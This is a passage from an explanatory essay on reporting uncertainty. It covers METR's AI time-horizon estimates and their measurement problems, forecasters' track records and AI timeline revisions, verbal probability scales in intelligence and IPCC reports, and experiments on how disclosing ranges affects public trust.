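| 135 days (Greenblatt, for 2025) | 6.5 times | 42 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 100 times |

The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the pace of growth. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's best estimate for Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Few tasks were hard enough to find the model's limit, because long tasks are expensive to create and to time.

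The human times are also uncertain, because METR had only a few successful human attempts for some tasks and used a rough estimate for others that had none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. But every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend up or down but doesn't change the doubling time. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error equals about four months of growth. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they were and could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

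A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

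### Which success rate and which tasks

METR also publishes time horizons for an 80% success rate, which are far shorter than those for a 50% rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gave a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes.

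Comparing time horizons at different success rates can distort the apparent growth. Setting the older model's 80% figure against the newer model's 50% figure makes the horizon appear to have grown 36-fold, while the reverse comparison makes AI appear to have got worse. When the success rate is held constant, the horizon grew about 3.3-fold at 50% and 6.9-fold at 80%. These figures are also approximate, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. Anyone quoting a time horizon should give the success rate in the same sentence.

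People who report an estimate should also say what kind of task it covers. METR's standard tasks are ones a computer can score automatically, and these are not a random sample of work. This resembles ascertainment bias in an epidemic, but here the tasks AI does well are more likely to be counted. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived that the graph is nearly meaningless. He points out that they involve no other agents and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty, both differences from real work that METR had already listed.

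*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, supports a milder version of this criticism. It found an acceleration on three measures, all of which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated their training on these subjects because answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

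Data from inside AI companies also suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure for public models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and argued that progress was also much slower on real work than on benchmarks.

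Witkin goes too far in calling the graph almost uninformative, because OpenAI's own figures were also rising quickly. Its success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks had been only 23% in March 2026, seven months earlier. Part of the difference in level may come from whose work was timed, since METR has estimated that an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. But a company deciding how many researchers to hire should rely more on the success rate for its own work than on the 27 hours.

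### How well people have forecast AI progress

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

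| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are poor results for both groups, though they are not four independent failures. A forecaster who expected slow progress in language models would be wrong on all four questions at once. On the full set of 38, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, when the institute scored them as individuals. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably,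 but the median did not clearly beat the trend either. The rule had some help from the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities. (Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about human extinction.)

In a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon, on METR's measure, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and were told that the record stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This new record was already above the public's median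 forecast for the end of the year and close to those of the other two groups.

The panel had also raised its expectations of AI more generally. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, but the share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but one would expect an upward shift if people had found AI progress faster than they had predicted.

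### Whether growth bias explains the errors

The panel's experts seem to have expected exponential growth, but at an old rate. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December would take one doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. An outdated growth rate fits the panel's answers better than the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria found, because if the experts had neglected compounding as badly as people do in the experiments, their median would have been far lower.

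The starting figure was also out of date. The 1.5-hour record left out Mythos Preview, which Naam dates to early 2026, because METR had not yet published a result for it. As with the official's 12-day lag, the panel forecast growth from a figure that was already too low. Including Mythos Preview alone would have roughly doubled it.

The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain this way. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, that is only about 2.4 doublings in about four years, or one roughly every 20 months. Even at the old seven-month pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. Growth bias would make forecasts fall further behind the trend as the date gets further away, but so would a deliberate judgment that progress was about to slow, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect that.

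The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasters do not generally fail to imagine rapid growth, because the same people expected too much of green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000 tonnes. The actual amount was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

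Growth bias probably explains some of the errors, but changes in the growth rate and late data explain at least as much of the error in the panel's year-end forecast. An easy part of the remedy is to give survey respondents the latest doubling time as well as the latest value, and to ask those who expect a slowdown what would cause it.

### When growth stops

An official who has learned to allow for growth can make the opposite mistake and extend a trend for too long. Suppose that 100 people in a district of 10,000 have a disease, and infections are doubling every five days. If that rate continued, the whole district would be infected in 33 days, and after that the forecast would exceed the population. In reality, growth slows because infected people meet fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease.

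The simplest S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call a logistic curve, allows for this. It starts with almost the same growth and then levels off.

| Day | Steady doubling | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 400 | 388 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,391 |
| 33 | 9,700 | 4,950 |

On day 10, the two curves differ by only 3%, which is far less than the error in any real case count. The official can therefore learn almost nothing from early data about where growth will stop, and has to rely on other knowledge, such as how many people are immune or what the government is about to do. Growth can also end long before any natural limit because people respond to the danger. This happened with Ebola in 2014, after a widely quoted projection had assumed no such response.

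AI progress has no equivalent of a population of 10,000 to cap it, so its limits are harder to identify. Companies could run short of money, electricity, chips or useful training data, or governments could restrict development. Growth could also speed up if AI starts doing much of the research itself. Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can produce dramatically different dates. The doubling time hardly affects when a model will reach a 40-hour working week, which is less than one doubling above METR's 27 hours. But a 2,000-hour working year is more than six doublings away, and would take about 22 months at the present pace but more than three and a half years at the old one.

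A measurement can also level off while the quantity it measures keeps growing. If laboratories can process only 500 tests a day, daily confirmed cases can't rise above 500, however fast the disease is spreading. Mythos Preview was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR has since added longer tasks. Without them, readers might have mistaken a plateau in the measurements for the slowdown that many people were expecting.

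### What to publish with the number

An estimate of a growing quantity needs a date, and the date should be when people caught the disease or when the AI model came out, as well as when the figure appeared. It also needs the usual lag, a range for the doubling time and the main things that could end the growth. The official from the first press conference could say:

"Laboratories had confirmed 40 cases by Tuesday evening. Those people caught the virus about 12 days earlier, on average. Cases have been doubling every four to seven days. If that has continued, there are now between 130 and 320 infections for every 40 confirmed cases. Closing schools could slow the spread. We will update these figures on Friday."

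This is longer than "40 cases", but a journalist could shorten it to "probably more than 100 infected" without misleading anybody. Infections that testing never detects would add to that number. The promise of an update on Friday matters because the figures will soon be wrong. After one doubling time, an estimate of a current total is only half the true total, so it makes sense to update at least that often. That means every few days for an outbreak and every three or four months for METR's time horizons.

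A similar statement for AI could be that, on tasks a computer can score, the best public model had a 50% time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If the doubling time stays between 3.6 and 7 months, the time horizon will be between about 49 and 86 hours in May 2027. Anyone could check that then, provided METR was still using comparable tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has kept an unusually open record of its changing estimates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, then personally expected AI to match the best human programmers in about 2030. By the end of the year, he did not expect even a slightly easier milestone, the "Automated Coder", until early 2032. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using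 AI to write software.

The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates earlier instead of later. Lifland changed his to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo changed his from late 2029 to mid-2028. They also cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. They explained that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, so readers could see both the new dates and the observation behind them.

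The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

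Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence came from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues used this to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They also said that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

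That disclosure is more useful than the new date because it shows how badly the old model had failed. It also gives readers a reason to be cautious about a new forecast by the same people, especially one that depends so much on a report about a single company and on a guess about what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending explains much of the acceleration, although METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now reacting to evidence that had been available for months.

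Until August 2026, the group's members had not agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down, so the earlier dates did not all rest on the same assumption. The milestones in the headlines also changed between April and November. A reader who compared "mid-2028" with "2027" would conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast by about a year, but the second date was for a more demanding milestone. The November update avoided this confusion by giving his August forecast for the same milestone next to the new one.

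## Choosing between words, numbers, ranges and confidence ratings

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

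They had all worked on the text without noticing the disagreement, and a reader had even less chance of noticing it. The official with 40 confirmed cases could cause the same confusion by calling a full hospital "a real possibility". The official could instead use a number, a range or a word with an agreed meaning, with or without a rating of the evidence, but each option leaves something out.

### Scales that fix the meaning of words

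Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the words set meanings. Their first chart had eleven phrases, each with its own odds, but they soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5), and none of them covered a 15% chance.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent disagreed, but he admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully he wrote. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed how people understood such terms. He found that they generally agreed on "probable" and a few equivalents but often disagreed on other terms.

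Kent never got his chart printed in every estimate, but official bodies now publish similar ones. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set its scale in the directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a third scale.

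| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
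| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

US intelligence analysts call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it only "likely". A 40% chance is "unlikely" to US analysts but a "realistic possibility" to their UK counterparts. The IPCC's categories also overlap, because anything "very likely" is also "likely".

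Scales can also conflict within one country. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which emergency planners in an English county use to rank local hazards, rates any likelihood above 25% as "very high". A hazard with a 30% chance is therefore "very high" on the county's scale and "unlikely" on the yardstick. Both labels can be sensible, since a 30% chance is high for a disaster, but someone who reads both documents needs the numbers.

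A scale is also useless if analysts ignore it. A former US analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework. The analyst proposes four categories instead of seven. The account of low use is one person's recollection, but it fits Kent's experience of trying to enforce a vocabulary on busy people.

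### How readers understand the IPCC's words

The psychologist David Budescu ran the best-known tests of a fixed scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as a forecast that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the scientists meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

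One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. The remaining volunteers saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

A quarter of the participants read "very likely" as less than 70%, though the IPCC means more than 90%. The other terms also drifted towards the middle. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped:

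| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the typical reader treated "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same. Some of the sentences contained awkward double negatives that might have confused people, for example that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

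Putting numbers beside the words reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53%, but 41% were still outside it even though the correct range was in front of the reader. The table that readers had to click a button to open helped much less. Among people who saw only words, 6% of the ranges they gave for these four phrases lay entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 13.5% among people who could open the table. An official who defines "likely" in an appendix will probably help few readers.

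*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the Illinois test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and again people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported an average reading of 62% for "very likely" in Budescu's research. That is far below the Illinois median, but a few very low answers lower an average much more than a median. Part of the shift toward 50% may occur because someone unsure about a phrase that means 95% can guess 40 points too low but only 5 points too high.

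Another remedy is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) described a scale whose boundaries came from what Americans said the words meant to them. About 40% of British and Australian answers agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers still disagreed, so better definitions don't remove the need to print the number. Budescu recommended doing both, and letting authors print a narrower range when they know more, such as "likely (65–75%)".

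Research on other risks mostly supports the same conclusion. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 earlier reviews and concluded that words alone work less well than numbers, and that a combination may be best. Twelve of the 17 reviews concerned health, so the evidence is stronger for communicating a fatality rate than for communicating a forecast about the year 2100.

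Numbers don't help if the event itself is vague. The IPCC said that a major ocean current was very unlikely to undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Two readers could agree that "very unlikely" meant a probability of less than 10% and still disagree about what would count as large or abrupt. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's guide for government analysts, makes the same point about a "10% chance of rain", which is unclear without a place and a period.

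### Why likelihood and confidence need separate statements

Ellsberg's two urns show why a probability alone is not enough. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the mixture in the other is unknown. The sensible estimate for drawing red is 50% in both, but looking at ten balls could change that estimate a great deal for the second urn and not for the first. A likelihood expresses direct uncertainty, which is about the outcome, and a confidence rating expresses indirect uncertainty, which is about the evidence behind the estimate.

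British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Under UK government guidance, they should also include a sentence on where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The IPCC uses five levels, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how consistent it is.

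Likelihood and confidence are easy to mix up when they appear together. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may notice only "high" and "attack". ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, the rule followed complaints from senior readers but had not ended the confusion. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products.

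The university's paper gives two invented examples. A report could plausibly state with moderate confidence that Sylvania will *probably* invade Freedonia tomorrow. According to the paper, it would be nonsensical to state with low confidence that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade.

A confidence rating is much more informative for an estimate of 50% than for one near certainty, because an estimate of 50% has room for large revisions in both directions. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of invasion at 97% but thinks that a report due tonight could lower it to 50%. Even if every other possible report would raise the estimate to 100%, the chance of a report that lowers it to 50% can be at most 6%, because a higher chance would already have pulled today's estimate below 97%. An analyst who expects large revisions should therefore not be near certainty.

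The same argument applies to probabilities near zero. Someone who estimates a 1% chance of disaster from very little evidence should explain how that evidence justifies such a low estimate. Climate scientists had this problem with the Antarctic ice.

### Sea-level rise in the IPCC's 2021 report

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge help hold it in place. If the shelves melt, the sheet could lose ice quickly. The glaciologist John Mercer warned of this in 1978 and said there was no way of knowing whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the first three IPCC reports left rapid ice loss out of their tables of projections. Those reports described a large contribution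 from Antarctica this century as "unlikely", "low" likelihood or "very unlikely", which presented a lack of understanding as a low probability.

In its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if greenhouse gas emissions are very high, according to *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a summary by ICCI, a group that campaigns on melting ice. This is a "likely" range, which the Hong Kong Observatory explains as having at least a 66% chance of containing the outcome. There could therefore be up to a one-in-three chance that the sea rises by less than 0.63 metres or more than 1.01, so a harbour engineer would be making a serious mistake by treating 1.01 metres as the maximum.

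The IPCC added that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes" (RealClimate, 2021). According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, models represent ice-sheet collapse poorly because scientists do not understand well enough how the ice interacts with the ocean, the air and the rock beneath it.

The IPCC combined conflicting projections of sea-level rise using a method called a probability box. Suppose one team of scientists gives the middle two-thirds of its probability to a rise of 0.6 to 0.9 metres, and another gives it to 0.7 to 1.6. The box covers 0.6 to 1.6, and both teams would give the rise at least about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. The width of the box shows how much the teams disagree, which an average of their forecasts would hide. The IPCC published one box with medium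 confidence, and a wider one with low confidence that allowed for poorly understood ice processes. It used the word "likely" only for the first.

Kent had recommended something similar. He wanted analysts to reserve the unmodified word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, as a signal that readers should plan for them. "Cannot be ruled out" serves the same purpose. Kent also warned that the signal would stop working if analysts used it for trivial possibilities, a danger for any agency that lists everything it cannot exclude.

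The IPCC's name for such a high-end outcome, a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, is less successful. The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* explains that the probability may be "low or not well known", but most people will hear only "low", so the label partly repeats the error of the early reports. "Unknown likelihood, high impact" would be more accurate, though it might alarm people more.

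### Strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has argued for years that a probability should come with a judgment of the knowledge behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) summarises this approach. An assessor gives a probability, or a range such as 25–50%, and then grades the supporting knowledge as strong, moderate or weak after considering the data, methods and main assumptions. The assessor can make the range concrete by comparing it with familiar events, such as getting two heads in two coin flips (25%) or one head in one flip (50%).

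The grade is mainly for decision-makers. If it is weak, they might collect more data before spending money, or choose a plan they can change later. Without the grade, they may rely heavily on a number that little evidence supports. A weak grade does not mean the assessors did a bad job. A careful team with data on 40 patients would get a weak grade, but its report may still be better than one from a team that has data on thousands and hides its assumptions.

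The main objection to giving a confidence rating alongside a probability, made in the National Intelligence University's paper, is that the same factors determine both. If poor evidence has already led an analyst to say 60% instead of 90%, a reader who sees "low confidence" may discount the estimate a second time and treat it as 50%. The UK guidance also treats confidence as a sign of how easily the judgment could change, which suggests a way to reduce this risk. An analyst can write "The estimate is 60%, and next week's survey could change it a lot", so that readers know when to check again and have no reason to discount the 60%.

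### Whether numbers give false precision

According to the UK guidance, the British agencies avoid figures such as 55% because most of their judgments do not rest on quantitative data and readers might see too much precision in a number. This worry is reasonable, because an analyst who writes "there is a 63% chance of a coup" appears to have a method for telling 63% from 62%, and no such method exists.

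But that is a reason to round the number or give a range, which the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit also recommends. Words, on the other hand, can suggest too little precision. Budescu, Broomell and Por suspected that readers' interpretations of a phrase often varied more than the scientists' own views did, which made the IPCC seem less sure than it was. When they tested narrower printed ranges, five or ten percentage points wide, readers gave narrower ranges themselves, which suggests that people can notice how precise a statement is if the writer tells them.

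In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser used experiments with national security professionals to test the objection that numbers create false certainty. Participants who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who saw words, whereas false certainty should have made them bolder. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. Overconfidence therefore seems to be a greater danger among people who produce the numbers than among those who read them, and the researchers thought that training might correct it.

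Giving a number is sometimes a mistake. The toolkit advises against publishing a range that leaves out a large known source of uncertainty, as a confidence interval around the WHO's 3.4% would have done. It also says that giving no figure may be better when analysts can quantify very little. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that even the IPCC's likelihoods are less uniform than they look, because some come from frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a long-run frequency, and others from Bayesian statistics, which treats it as a degree of belief.

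### Very small probabilities

Verbal scales work worst for rare events. On the British yardstick, "remote chance" covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in a million, although a government might spend billions to prevent the first and nothing on the second. Staffordshire's planners split the same range into three, with boundaries at 0.2% and 1%. Finer distinctions require numbers, and the way people write those numbers matters a great deal.

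*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) describes a 2023 survey by the institute that asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5%, or 1 in 20, when people answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The format may not have caused the whole difference between the medians. People who answered in odds also saw examples of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning, which may have prompted them to think in millions. A percentage scale can also influence answers, because someone who thinks an event will practically never happen may type 1%, which is 10,000 times too high for a one-in-a-million risk. The survey can't show which median is closer to what people believed, and many of them may have had no settled belief.

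Bouchard used the result to argue that question wording might also distort the institute's later survey on AI. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote that survey, agreed that framing matters but replied that the result reflected the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and wasn't evidence about survey wording in general. That seems right for events with a 30% or 60% chance, where both formats offer obvious answers. But the problem remains for rare catastrophes, so anyone quoting a survey about one should always say how people had to answer. A better survey would use each format with a separate group and publish both medians.

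The toolkit recommends keeping the bottom number the same when comparing fractions. For example, the official's two fatality rates, 1 in 10 and 1 in 500, are easier to compare as 50 in 500 and 1 in 500. It also warns that some people take "1 in 100" to mean that researchers studied only 100 people.

### One estimate in five forms

Suppose the official's analysts think there is about a 70% chance that the district's hospitals will fill every intensive-care bed by 30 June. Their models use only ten days of cases and give estimates from 60% to 75%.

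| Form | Statement | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "The hospitals will probably run out of intensive-care beds by 30 June." | In speech, when listeners would do the same thing at 60% or 90% |
| Number | "There is about a 70% chance that they will run out by 30 June." | When someone will put the figure into a calculation, or score the forecast later |
| Range | "The chance is between 60% and 75%." | When models or experts disagree, and the disagreement could change the decision |
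| Word with range | "They are likely (60–75%) to run out by 30 June." | In a written statement for a mixed audience, and whenever there is no good reason to choose another form |
| Word with range, then confidence | "They are likely (60–75%) to run out by 30 June. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we have only ten days of data. Friday's figures could change it substantially." | When the evidence is weak and the reader could wait, gather more data or choose a plan that is easy to reverse |

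A hospital manager might have to decide whether to hire extra nurses for $350,000 to prevent a shortage that would cost $500,000. Hiring is worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 70%. "Probably" doesn't help the manager decide, and the single number is exactly 70%. The range shows that hiring is worthwhile under some models but not others, and the last form gives the manager a reason to ask the nursing agency to hold the offer until Friday.

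## Deciding how much uncertainty to disclose

An official might hesitate to read out the fullest of the five statements about intensive-care beds, which includes a low confidence rating and a warning that Friday's figures could change the estimate. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, describe a widespread fear that people will take admitted doubt as a sign of incompetence. They cite one group of researchers who argued that pushing for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. Other people expect hiding doubt to do more harm later. Anne Marthe van der Bles said in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may react badly if they end up feeling misled.

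Both fears could be right, since the first is about the day of the announcement and the second about the following months. Early research did not settle even the first. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues reports that in studies of environmental health risks, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite.

### What a range does to trust

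The 2020 experiments involved 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate and a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

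| | Estimate only | Estimate with range | Estimate with verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two columns are small enough to be due to chance, but the verbal caveat lowered the number's score by a full point. It also made the number seem much more uncertain than the range did. The range for unemployment was only about 5% either side of the estimate, while the word "somewhat" left readers to imagine the size of the error.

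In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. Someone who doesn't follow unemployment statistics can't easily tell whether a gap of 142,000 is wide.

The third experiment compared seven ways of qualifying a news report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. This time the range was very wide, from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when the range came after the estimate, but it did when the range replaced the estimate or when the text said "±99,000". The word "estimated" did not reduce trust in the number, but readers who saw it thought the number was just as certain as readers who saw no qualification did. None of the seven versions significantly reduced trust in the civil servants behind the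 figures.

The fourth experiment was about immigration and used a sample chosen to match the UK population. Again, only an explicit verbal caveat reduced trust in the number. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the caveat and the ranges as everyone else did.

The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those who saw the range thought the number slightly less certain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. About three-quarters of respondents were men and about three-quarters had degrees, so the result may not hold for everyone who reads the news.

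It is reasonable for readers to trust an estimate that unemployment fell by 116,000 less once they learn that it may have fallen by only 17,000. Losing trust in the statisticians would be worse, because people would then discount their next figure too. Across the first four experiments, giving a range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while the verbal caveat reduced it slightly. No form of disclosure significantly increased trust, so officials shouldn't expect an immediate gain in trust from disclosing uncertainty.

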